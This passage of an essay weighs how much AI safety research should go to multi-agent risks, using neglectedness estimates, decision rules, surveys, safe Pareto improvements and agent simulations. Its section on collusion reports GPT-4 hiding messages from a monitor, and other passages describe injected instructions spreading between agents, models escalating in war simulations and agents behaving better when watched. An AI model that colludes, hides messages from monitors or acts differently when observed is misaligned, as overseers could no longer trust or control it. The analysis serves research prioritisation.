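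A second worry is that the existing split may contain information. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* describes a world in which all funders are well informed and share the same values. They would move money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere, so a new grant would do no more good in a field with few people than in a field with many. Such funders would choose a split of 550 and 50 if *p* were 0.6 and *a* were 0.14. Someone who estimates *a* at 0.5 should perhaps consider what the others know and settle on a value in between. If that value were 0.32, the advantage would fall from 3.7 to about 2.3.

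How far to defer depends on why the field is small. The same essay recommends looking for causes that people neglect for reasons unrelated to how much good the work would do. This field is plausibly one of them, because a company profits from making its own model obedient, while the benefits of preventing conflict between different companies' models go mostly to everybody else.

### Are returns really logarithmic?

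Treating each doubling of research effort as equally valuable is a shortcut, but it has a justification beyond convenience. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field with many unrelated problems whose difficulty varies enormously. Some take one person-year, some ten and some a thousand, with a similar number at each level. If harder problems aren't systematically more valuable, and people solve the easy ones first, each doubling of effort produces about the same benefit. He argues that something similar holds for a single problem of unknown difficulty. If nobody knows whether it will take 10 person-years or 10,000, each doubling of effort gives a similar chance of solving it.

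Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, found support for this pattern in data on drug approvals, industrial costs and past research progress. But whether the same data show diminishing returns depends on the units. The discussion under *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* gives the example of computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors takes 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many transistors because a doubling is now so much bigger. For safety research, the natural unit is probably the chance of catastrophe. It can't go below zero, so returns must diminish eventually, but that doesn't determine how fast.

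Returns to research effort may diminish more slowly than the logarithm implies. Cotton-Barratt tried a spreadsheet model in which people work simultaneously on 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Going from 1,000 units of effort to 2,000 reduced the value of an extra unit by a factor of only about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. He suspects this is an artefact, because the model runs out of problems, while researchers in real fields tend to find new ones.

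The difference greatly affects the split. Karnofsky guesses that in causes such as AI risk, ten times the money would accomplish only about twice as much. Those returns diminish steeply, but if the same rule holds at every scale, they diminish less steeply between 50 and 550 people than logarithmic returns would. The table keeps *p* at 0.6 and sets *a*, which compares the two sides at equal levels of effort, to 0.5.

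| How returns diminish | Best split (unipolar/multipolar) | Value of the next multipolar hire relative to a unipolar one, at 550 and 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100/0 | 0.3 |
| Four times the effort does twice the good | 90/10 | 1.1 |
| Ten times the effort does twice the good | 83/17 | 1.8 |
| Each doubling adds the same amount | 75/25 | 3.7 |

Much of the 3.7 therefore comes from the choice of curve. The direction of the result holds under every curve except constant returns, but a 10% advantage is too small to base a policy on, given how rough the other inputs are.

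The logarithm also fails near zero, where it makes the first researcher infinitely valuable. Cotton-Barratt warns that the approximation can break down at the beginning of a field, and a field of 50 people may well be at that stage. One fix is to count relevant work that people already do elsewhere. If economists and computer security researchers provide the equivalent of 100 extra people on the multipolar side, and nobody outside helps the unipolar side, the advantage drops to 1.2.

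### Projects that need a minimum size

Returns can also rise at first. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that the fifth member of staff can easily add more than the fourth, because a larger team can specialise and some costs, such as registering as an organisation, are the same at any size. *A cause can be too neglected* applies this to whole causes, where set-up costs may use up a small investment but not a large one.

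For example, suppose a shared test environment for multi-agent experiments costs $3 million to build and produces nothing until it is finished. Each $1 million spent on it after that does 3 units of good, compared with 1 unit for $1 million of ordinary grants. A funder with $2 million should make ordinary grants. A funder with $10 million would get 10 units from ordinary grants, 11 from dividing the money evenly, and 21 from putting everything into the test environment.

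Comparing what the next dollar would achieve on each side would miss the best option here, because the first dollar for the test environment achieves nothing. *Concave and convex altruism* calls this kind of comparison myopic and recommends funding such projects properly or not at all. In the essay's example, a zoo would rather have a whole lion or a whole zebra than half of each.

Small funders can avoid the problem by pooling their money or holding a donor lottery. If ten people with $1 million each draw lots for the right to direct the whole $10 million, each has a one-in-ten chance of producing 21 units. That is an average of 2.1 units each, compared with the one unit each would have produced alone.

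If groups need a minimum size to do useful work, the best overall split could shift either way. If the 50 multipolar researchers work in groups of two or three, a few more people in the right groups might be worth more than the model implies. If a funder spreads new posts across groups that stay too small, those posts might add almost nothing. If the entire safety field had only 40 people, the 75/25 rule would put ten on the multipolar side, but if useful work there needed 20, it would be better to have none.

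Nobody knows exactly where such thresholds lie, so a grant that probably falls short still has some chance of being enough. Averaging over those chances gives a smoother curve. The formula is therefore more reliable for a whole field over several years than for one grant.

### Choosing without odds

A funder who refuses to name a value for *p* can use a decision rule called minimax regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines the regret of an action as the difference between what it achieves and what the best available action would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule is to choose the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

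*Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) illustrates the rule's appeal with an invented disease, x-pox, that kills everyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. A health agency can give everyone the same treatment, in which case everyone lives or everyone dies, or it can give each treatment to half the population, which is certain to save exactly half. Manski thinks there are reasonable arguments for either choice.

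Unlike splitting patients between treatments for x-pox, splitting AI researchers doesn't save half of humanity for certain, since everyone ends up in the same future. Funding both kinds of AI research also doesn't reveal which future is coming, whereas Manski notes that if x-pox came in two waves, the first patients would reveal which treatment works.

The rule still gives an answer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) sets out Manski's formula for two options, A and B, whose values lie between known lower limits *L* and upper limits *U*. The share for B is

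(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) / [(*U*<sub>B</sub> − *L*<sub>A</sub>) + (*U*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>)].

Suppose unipolar work is worth between 0 and 1, and multipolar work between 0 and 0.5. Minimax regret then gives multipolar work a share of 0.5 / 1.5, or one-third. This formula assumes that returns don't diminish. Even then, minimax regret splits the money where maximizing expected value would put it all on one side.

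The drawback is that the split doesn't depend on *p* at all. It is 67/33 whether the chance of a unipolar future is 1% or 99%, which is hard to accept for anyone who has even weak evidence about that chance. The split also depends heavily on the best case. If someone persuades the funder that multipolar work could be worth 2 instead of 0.5, its share rises from a third to two-thirds, however unlikely that value is.

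A compromise is to apply minimax regret only to the values of *p* that seem defensible. With *p* anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, *a* = 0.5 and logarithmic returns, it gives a split of 66/34. Expected value with *p* = 0.5 gives 67/33, so the two rules give nearly the same split once both use the same evidence. Dividing the researchers into 550 and 50 would be almost perfect if *p* is really 0.8, but if *p* is 0.2, it would be as bad as losing about 65% of them. With 66/34, the worst case is like losing 19%.

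*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) applies minimax regret to a related decision, in which an AI company must divide its computing power between stronger models, safety research and customers before anyone knows how productive the safety research will be. In Gan's simulations, committing early to fixed shares did little harm, except where safety work also made the models more capable. This is mildly encouraging for a funder who must choose a split without knowing *a*, although the result comes from one model of a different choice.

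An even simpler rule is to give every option the same amount. *Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* summarises a result from finance that equal shares are approximately the best protection against the worst case when all the options are highly and similarly uncertain. But the same futures can be listed as options in different ways, which changes the split. Listing "unipolar" and "multipolar" gives 50/50, while listing one unipolar future and three multipolar ones (rival states, rival companies and rival AIs) gives 25/75.

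### Portfolios and worldviews

In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, Krakovna (2017) argued early for spreading safety work across different assumptions. She listed several on which researchers disagreed, such as how similar future AI will be to today's and whether it will be one unified agent or many separately trained parts. She considered a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. Her example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose theoretical work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

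Her list doesn't include an assumption about how many powerful systems there will be, but one would fit. Her argument resembles the way the model favors the side with fewer people, since the first researchers to take an assumption seriously are usually the most valuable. But there are always more assumptions than researchers to cover them. Without something like *p* and *a*, the portfolio approach can justify having some people on multipolar work but can't determine whether that should be 5% or 50% of them.

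Karnofsky's version, worldview diversification, is for larger disagreements. A funder puts substantial resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of beliefs that may mix facts, morals and methods. One worldview might put farm animals first, and another the prevention of global catastrophes. Suppose a funder has ten units of money and ten worldviews, one of which seems five times as good as each of the others, so that the first unit spent on it does 5 units of good instead of 1. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the favourite does 10 units of good, while giving one unit to each does 5 + 9 = 14. Karnofsky adds that the case for splitting fails if one worldview is better by several orders of magnitude.

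He also argues from fairness. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' priorities. With the same diminishing returns, the rich person would give up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, and the others would gain a lot.

This argument is weaker for polarity, which is mostly a factual question. Two funders who disagree about *p* may want the same thing, and can compare both kinds of research by how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe. They could average their estimates instead of negotiating a deal between worldviews. Fairness matters more if they disagree about values, such as whether a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. That disagreement affects *a*, and forecasting can't resolve it.

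In *Update on cause prioritization at Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2018) later proposed dividing money into "buckets" according to how plausible each worldview is, how much is at stake if it is right, and what such fairness agreements would require. The first two criteria closely resemble *p* and *a*.

His experience also suggests a minimum level of staffing. In 2016 he saw a huge benefit in having one person work full-time on a cause, with one to three colleagues following it closely enough to give informed feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns to adding more staff. A large funder who puts *p* at 0.85, and so sees no reason to shift the field's split of effort, could still employ one grantmaker who knows the multipolar side well.

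## How neglected is multi-agent safety?

Probably between 20 and 65 people worked full-time on multi-agent safety in 2025, or 2% to 11% of technical AI safety research. The range is wide mostly because people disagree about what belongs to the field. Even an exact headcount wouldn't be enough to judge how neglected the field is, because neglectedness also depends on how many people could do useful work in it.

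### Counting the people

The most detailed estimate comes from *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, by Arb Research, a research consultancy. It sorts work from the year to 30 November 2025 into about 70 research agendas and guesses the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) for most of them. Six of the agendas are under the heading "multi-agent first".

| Agenda | What it studies | FTEs |
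|---|---|---|
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | How AI agents behave strategically towards one another | 10 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | Ways to test and audit groups of agents | 10–15 |
| Aligning to context | Fitting AI to roles in human practices and institutions | 5 |
| Aligning to the social contract | Rules for AI that people with different values could accept | 5–10 |
| Aligned to who? | How to take many cultures and communities into account | 5–15 |
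| Aligning what? | Markets, cultures and institutions as things to align | 5–10 |

The six add up to 40–65 people. Only the first two are clearly about harm that arises when AI systems interact, so a narrow definition of multi-agent safety leaves 20–25 people. For example, a project on whose values a chatbot should reflect concerns many people but needs only one AI.

For comparison, the review gives 100–200 FTEs for reverse engineering, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a model's internal algorithms. That is at least four times the narrow multi-agent figure. The review gives over 500 FTEs for "iterative alignment", which mostly means adjusting a model's training until the model behaves better.

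These are all rough guesses. The reviewers say they aren't specialists in most of the areas, spent only about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The estimates may also count some people twice, since the same people can appear under several agendas, according to the review's *Methodology* page. Seven of the nine people named under "tools" and all ten people and groups named under "aligning what?" are also named under "theory". This overlap doesn't inflate the total if the estimates divide each person's time between agendas. If they don't, the narrow field might have only 10–15 people.

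Other choices in the review make the field look smaller than it is. The review leaves out security, which excludes research on how attackers could exploit networks of agents. It also puts some multi-agent work under other headings. For example, it lists a study of language models scheming against one another with the tests for scheming, and it lists debate, a method in which two AIs argue in front of a judge, as a separate agenda.

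### What share of the field is that?

Another headcount from September 2025, compiled organisation by organisation, found about 600 FTEs in technical AI safety. By these two counts, multi-agent safety makes up 3–4% of the field on the narrow definition and 7–11% on the broad one.

The two counts measure different things. The 600 includes only 30 people at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, whereas Arb Research counts more than 500 people working on iterative alignment alone, most of them in the companies' training teams. If the 600 included all of those people, fewer than 100 would be left for everything else.

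The organisation count mainly covers groups that describe themselves as working on safety, so it misses many Chinese groups, as well as academics who do similar work under another name. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that his group had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The list also includes one organisation twice.

Taking the numerator and denominator from the same source is safer. The low estimates in the Arb review add up to well over 900 people, including 20 in multi-agent safety on the narrow definition and 40 on the broad one. Of the review's roughly 800 links to papers and posts, 24 are under the two narrow agendas and 62 under all six. The organisation count lists only two groups in its "multi-agent alignment" category. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer's group has eight people, and a company called Softmax has three.

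| How to calculate the share | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| People in the review, divided by the other count's 600 | 3–4% | 7–11% |
| Low-end estimates from the review only | About 2% or less | About 4% or less |
| Links in the review | 3% | 8% |
| The organisation count's own category | 2% | No figure |

The narrow share is therefore low, at 2–4%, however one calculates it. The broad share is less certain, and its relevance depends on whether one thinks research on pluralism and institutions would help prevent conflict or collusion between AIs.

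### Papers and money

Counts of papers put multi-agent safety's share of research between zero and almost a fifth. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put each paper in the category that fitted it best, with 31 in human feedback, 19 in interpretability and none in multi-agent safety.

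That zero is partly a result of the search method. A paper had to be on a company's website or have a first author who worked there, and the search of preprints looked for safety terms in titles. The search therefore missed DeepMind's "Melting Pot", a set of test environments that measure, among other things, whether agents cooperate. DeepMind also had a team working on game theory and multi-agent systems that didn't describe its work as safety. Delaney and colleagues point all of this out and say that their figure understates what the companies were doing.

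At the other extreme, *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) reviews 262 papers on checking that AI agents work as intended, and classes 47 of them (18%) as mainly about multi-agent systems. Although multi-agent papers are common here, most rely on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), few involve monitoring systems while they run, and none builds an assurance case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough to use.

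Multi-agent security is also getting more attention from researchers. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on systems of language-model agents, cites seven earlier reviews that focus on multi-agent systems and about ten more on agent security or related topics. This many reviews shows that people are working on the subject, though it is easier to review the problems than to solve them.

The paper counts also show that headcounts miss many people who contribute to safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics, with 20,690 authors. It classes 2,874 of them as purely about safety. Most of the authors presumably spend only part of their time on such work, but 600 full-time people probably didn't write all the safety papers.

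There doesn't seem to be a reliable figure for spending on multi-agent safety. The Arb review doesn't collect funding figures. *Safety Research Allocation Model*, a wiki page, isn't worth relying on because its figures are inconsistent. It says that multi-agent safety gets less than $20 million a year and needs $60–80 million, but also that the field's share of safety funding is 5% and should be 15%, and that the gap is $70 million. If ten percentage points are worth $70 million, then 5% is $35 million, not less than $20 million.

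A rough estimate of spending from the headcount is probably better. If each researcher costs $250,000 a year, the narrow field would cost about $5–6 million a year and the broad one $10–16 million. All the problems with the headcounts also affect these figures, and the cost per researcher is only an assumption.

### Critch's forecast for 2030

In 2020 Critch, who helped create the grid that sorts research by numbers of people and AI systems, scored ten research areas by how neglected they were in 2015 and 2020 and how neglected he expected them to be in 2030. He also scored how much each area helps to prevent human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores "entirely subjective". Five of the areas are below, and a score of 10 means most neglected or most helpful.

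| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | In 2020 | In 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment. Critch expected it to keep growing because agents that learn against one another create increasingly hard problems for each other, which is good training. If the neglect score fell in a straight line from 4 in 2020 to 0 in 2030, it would be 1.6 in 2026.

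Even if multi-agent reinforcement learning were not neglected at all, multi-agent safety still could be. Critch rated multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he thought it would most likely be used to help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, which might be dangerous. He saw more promise in getting separately trained agents to cooperate when they have reasons to compete, since this could prevent conflicts that harm bystanders, but he worried that machines might also learn to cooperate at people's expense. He doubted that the field would become more civic-minded unless arguments like his changed how its researchers thought. He considered accountability, the only area he placed in the multi/multi cell of the grid, much more helpful and expected it to still be fairly neglected in 2030.

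His forecast of growth looks good so far. Plenty of work in 2026 studies systems with many agents, although much of it is on language-model agents rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense. His interpretability forecast also looks good, since at least 100 people now work on reverse engineering alone. His doubt about civic-mindedness has held up less well, because some companies and public bodies now treat multi-agent safety as a subject in its own right. Still, the lack of assurance cases suggests he was right to expect much more research on making groups of agents work than on showing that they are safe.

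### Would the next researcher do more good here?

A low headcount makes multi-agent safety look like an excellent place for the next researcher. In the earlier example with 50 multipolar researchers out of 600, the next multipolar hire was worth 3.7 times as much as the next unipolar one. With the same odds and values but only 22 multipolar researchers, the advantage is nearly ninefold. (This treats multi-agent and multipolar research as the same thing, which they aren't.)

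Outside help could again remove much of that advantage. Game theorists, for instance, have studied bargaining, threats and commitment for decades. If 1,000 academics in game theory and multi-agent learning are each a tenth as useful for safety as a dedicated researcher, the advantage falls from about 9 to 1.6.

It is hard to say how large that discount should be. Delaney and colleagues note that AI systems differ from the agents that such fields usually study. For example, an AI can meet an exact copy of itself, and two AIs might be able to show each other their code, which could make promises easier to trust. Researchers can't simply borrow work on those cases from economics. Single-agent alignment also gets outside help from computer scientists who make models more reliable for commercial reasons, so a fair comparison would count outsiders on both sides.

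Companies may do some of the work anyway, because customers will pay for AI agents that deal well with other agents. But if agents from three companies cause a crash together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so each company has less reason to worry about its reputation and regulators find it harder to write rules. Testing different companies' agents together also requires competitors to cooperate, which takes time, might expose trade secrets and could raise problems under competition law. For these reasons, Delaney and colleagues listed multi-agent safety as one of three areas that companies had barely published on and probably wouldn't have much more incentive to pursue later.

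Funders make a similar distinction. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, expects market forces to solve some multi-agent problems while others "fall through the gaps". The Cooperative AI Foundation prefers to fund work that it thinks is unlikely to happen otherwise. This suggests that coordination within one company's team of agents is much less neglected than harms to people outside the companies involved, even if both count as multi-agent safety.

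A lack of company papers is also weaker evidence of neglect than it looks. Delaney and colleagues also found no papers on AI control, research on keeping a model from doing damage even if it is misaligned. By the end of 2025, Arb Research listed all three companies among those working on it. Unlike multi-agent safety, control is something a company can use on its own models without anyone else's help, but the example still shows that a finding of no papers can quickly become outdated.

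### Is it small because it is hard?

Agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents and goals are, is a warning against choosing a research area only because it is neglected, since a newcomer might have the field almost to themselves and still achieve nothing. Critch thought it would still be the most neglected of his ten areas in 2030. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, although there were few papers in the early years. One reason people left was doubt that the field would produce results in time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Critch estimated was responsible for about half the world's progress in the area, moved away from it because it had grown more pessimistic about this.

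Experts don't seem to see multi-agent safety that way. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked researchers to rate areas of technical safety from 1 to 5 on importance and tractability. An area was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. This is close to asking directly about marginal value, so the survey is more useful here than another headcount.

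| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank by the two multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7th |
| Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 8th |
| Safety and emergent functionality in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 11th |

The survey covered 105 areas, but 29 had too few ratings to rank, so these ranks are out of 76. Each is based on ratings from six or seven people. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had scored the area's tractability one point lower, it would have dropped from 7th to 10th.

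The survey's sample is also a problem, since only 53 of the 515 people invited took part. The survey recruited mainly from researchers whose papers it cited as examples of each area, and asked them to rate the areas they knew. People who have chosen to work on multi-agent systems probably rate the subject more highly than others would. The same bias affects every area on the list, though, so it is a better reason to ignore the high scores than the ranking.

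The survey also defined "important" as likely to reduce the risk of harm that kills more than 100 people or costs more than $10 billion, which would include a bad market crash caused by trading agents. The scores are therefore less useful to someone who cares mainly about human extinction or a war between rival AIs. Still, the survey makes it less likely that multi-agent safety is a small field because nothing useful can be done. The experts were more hopeful about measurement and security than about emergent behaviour, which might be the harder problem.

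Multi-agent safety could merit more researchers even if it is fairly hard. If difficulty made each doubling of multi-agent work only a third as valuable, the ninefold advantage would still be about threefold. But if the 1,000 helpful academics also existed, the next hire would do about twice as much good on unipolar work.

The right size for the field also depends on how much is at stake in it. If multi-agent problems account for 3% of the risk that research could remove, then about 3% of researchers should work on them, and the small headcount is no reason to add more. The people in a headcount also aren't all equally useful. In the forum discussion *is ai safety still neglected*, one contributor guessed that fewer than 200 people were thinking about AI safety full-time and fewer than 50 were doing promising work on existential risk from AI. A fourfold difference between those two counts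 would change the conclusion as much as most disputes over definitions.

Given these uncertainties, the case for adding another researcher to multi-agent safety seems modest, and it applies mainly to problems that span several companies or countries and that few academics or firms have a reason to solve. It doesn't justify multiplying the value of any project labelled "multi-agent" by nine.

### Is neglect falling in 2026?

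Attention to multi-agent safety has grown. The Arb review had no "multi-agent first" section before 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes "multi-agent stability" among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. It also recommends research on attacking groups of agents to find their weaknesses. But it describes practice around multi-agent systems as less mature than practice for some of the other principles, and still a matter for research.

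Google DeepMind and its partners have offered $10 million, which, if fully spent, could pay for almost two years of work by the whole narrow field as it stood in 2025. Some of the money will probably go to academics who already do related work, so it may add fewer people to the field than the total suggests.

Multi-agent safety becomes less neglected relative to other safety research only if it grows faster. Arb Research estimates that technical safety as a whole is growing by about 20% a year. If multi-agent safety grew by 50% a year from 22 people out of 600, and everything else grew by 20%, its share would double in about three years. It would take nearly ten years to reach the 25% share recommended in the earlier example.

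## What does multi-agent safety research do, and how much of it needs a multipolar world?

Headcounts for multi-agent safety include both people whose work would be just as useful to a single company with no rivals and people whose work would be almost pointless in that case. How useful a project would be without rivals depends on the kind of failure it tries to prevent and how its remedy works.

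### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of groups of AI agents into three types, depending on the agents' objectives and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars move right to let an ambulance pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models. Miscoordination is most likely when one principal runs several agents, since separate principals rarely want exactly the same thing. It should become rarer as AI improves, because agents with the same goal have no reason to mislead one another about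 their plans.

A conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals end up with one outcome although another would have been better for some of them and worse for none. This broad definition includes wars, lawsuits and the overfishing of a lake. More capable AI won't necessarily help avoid conflict, because a clever agent may still gain by bluffing or taking more than its share.

Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. Many German petrol stations began adopting automatic pricing algorithms in 2017. In markets with two competitors, this raised profit margins by 28%, which suggests that the algorithms learned not to undercut each other. Collusion can also happen within a single company that uses one AI to supervise another. In a 2024 experiment, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable monitor 26% of the time. Several proposed safety methods rely on AIs checking one another,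 and would fail if the AIs colluded.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make these failures more likely:

- Agents may hide information from one another.
- Small errors can spread through a network.
- Competition can favour aggressive or deceptive agents.
- Agents that keep adapting to one another can become unstable, as in the flash crash.
- Agents may have no way to make believable promises.
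- A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.
- Attackers have more ways in.

Most of these problems can arise even when all the agents have a single owner. When Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, its score on factual questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. In another experiment, a single doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents, which passed it on in routine exchanges. Hidden information and promises that aren't credible, however, are mainly problems between agents with different goals.

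### Bargaining and commitment

Rivals sometimes fight even though both would prefer a deal, because neither can trust the other's promises or because both expect to win. Research on bargaining and commitment is meant to prevent such fights. AI agents might be able to show each other their code and keep promises that people can't, such as erasing a secret after using it.

The same abilities make threats more believable. The Soviet Union built its Perimeter system to guarantee nuclear retaliation even if its leaders were out of action, which strengthened the threat but left little chance to correct a mistake. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes two AIs that want the same resource. Each locks its successor into demanding 60% of it, and finds out too late that the other has done the same. The demands add up to 120%, and neither side can back down.

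A safe Pareto improvement is a way to make such clashes less costly without first agreeing on who should win. Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduced the idea. They imagine principals who each send a representative to play a game, meaning any situation in which the result depends on everyone's choices. By default, each principal tells its representative to do as well as it can. Suppose the principals jointly agree on new instructions, which turn the original game *G* into a new game *G*′. Then *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if, with certainty,

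*u<sub>i</sub>*(outcome of *G*′) ≥ *u<sub>i</sub>*(outcome of *G*) for every principal *i*,

where *u<sub>i</sub>* measures how good an outcome is for principal *i*. "Safe" refers to the certainty. Nobody has to predict how the representatives would have played the original game.

The certainty depends on two assumptions. The first is that representatives never choose an option that is worse for them than another option whatever the other representatives do. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs.

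In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want a desert with oil under it. The two parliaments could forbid their negotiators to raise an army, but tell them to treat a deadlock as if it were as bad as war. The negotiators should then make the same demands as before, but if both insist on having the desert, the result is a deadlock instead of a war.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a small numerical example based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. In this version, Player 2 can also concede. Each cell lists Player 1's payoff, then Player 2's.

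| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Player 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The players' total payoff is largest, at 8, when Player 2 concedes, but Player 2 always does better by swerving, so nobody expects a concession. The players could agree that Player 2 will concede and that they will split the 8 equally. But a player who expects to get 5 by daring while the other swerves would refuse 4.

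Instead, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. Both have bound themselves in advance to actions and payments that depend on what they write, and that produce these payoffs:

| | Player 2 writes "dare" | Player 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Unless both players write "dare", Player 2 concedes and Player 1 hands over part of the 8. Player 2 receives 3 if only Player 1 writes "dare", 5 if only Player 2 does, and 4 if both write "swerve". If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a 5-in-12 chance that both actually dare and a 7-in-12 chance that both swerve, which gives each of them −2 on average.

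Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs like this doesn't change anyone's reasons for choosing one option over another. In both games, for example, daring is better only if the other player has less than a one in six chance of daring. The players should therefore write down whatever they would have done in the original game. Whichever options they choose, neither player loses by the change and at least one gains.

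The agreement has to keep the outcome bad for both players when both write "dare". If it gave them 4 each instead, "dare" would be the best choice whatever the other player wrote. Both would write it, and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would get only 4.

The example relies on payments and enforceable commitments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's experiments on randomly generated games, letting players pay each other made safe Pareto improvements much more common than under earlier methods. But real rivals may have no form of payment that both sides value and no court to enforce the deal. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores one alternative, promises that the other side can check afterwards.

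Even if an agreement would benefit everyone, agents may refuse to join it. If conflict becomes less harmful, one side might demand more, which gives its rival a reason to stay out. DiGiovanni suggests making the same demands whether or not the other side takes part. The two sides might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which would give them a new bargaining problem.

This research can also clash with single-agent alignment. One kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an AI a surrogate goal, a new aim that it values slightly more than its real one, so that rivals threaten the new aim instead. A developer might sensibly forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. DiGiovanni points out that if a war had killed the humans, this rule would stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal, and thinks a narrow exception would add very little risk. That seems optimistic, since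 an AI that is allowed to change its own values when it can't reach anyone is close to what much single-agent research is meant to prevent.

A developer that runs many copies of one model has little use for any of this. It can give them all the same goal, and if two of them want the same resource, it can decide which gets it. The mathematics might help a single designer who sets rules for other people's agents. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) considers someone who can decide whether Alice and Bob play Chicken or receive $5 each. A company could compare rules for its customers' agents in the same way. But those customers could also sign ordinary contracts, which the company could enforce.

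### Simulated societies of agents

Researchers can also put AI agents in an artificial world, let them interact for many rounds and watch for trouble. They vary the underlying model, the number of agents, how alike the agents are, whether they can talk and what the rules reward. Some experiments compare a group with a single agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Security* asks for research on whether cooperation survives when someone adds a few malicious agents or corrupts important data. Hammond and colleagues describe three simulations from 2024:

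| Setting | What varied | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shared lake, pasture or pollution limit | 15 language models | Whether the resource survived | Even the best models kept it alive only 54% of the time |
| A repeated dilemma in which later agents inherit successful strategies | Claude, GPT-4 or Gemini | How often agents cooperated | Claude 80–90%; GPT-4 about 70% and falling; Gemini often under 60% |
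| Eight countries, each with an AI in charge | Five language models | Arms races and aggressive moves | All five models escalated in some form |

The second simulation is probably the most informative of the three, because it suggests that models of similar ability can produce very different societies, which testing one agent at a time might not reveal. But these models are much weaker than the best ones in late 2026, so the percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

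Even with newer models, results may still fail to transfer. Running thousands of copies of the best models is expensive, so researchers may have to use smaller ones instead. Artificial worlds also leave out things like the courts, insurers and journalists around real fishing fleets, and a capable agent may find options that the designers never thought of. An agent that recognises a simulation might also behave better than it would outside.

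Many theoretical results about groups of learning agents assume that all the agents learn in a similar way, which is unrealistic for products of competing companies. Some groups are also chaotic, meaning that tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes, and in theoretical work this becomes more common as the number of agents grows. A simulation of such a group might show that a crash is possible but not when to expect one. Simulations are therefore better at finding dangers than at showing that a system is safe.

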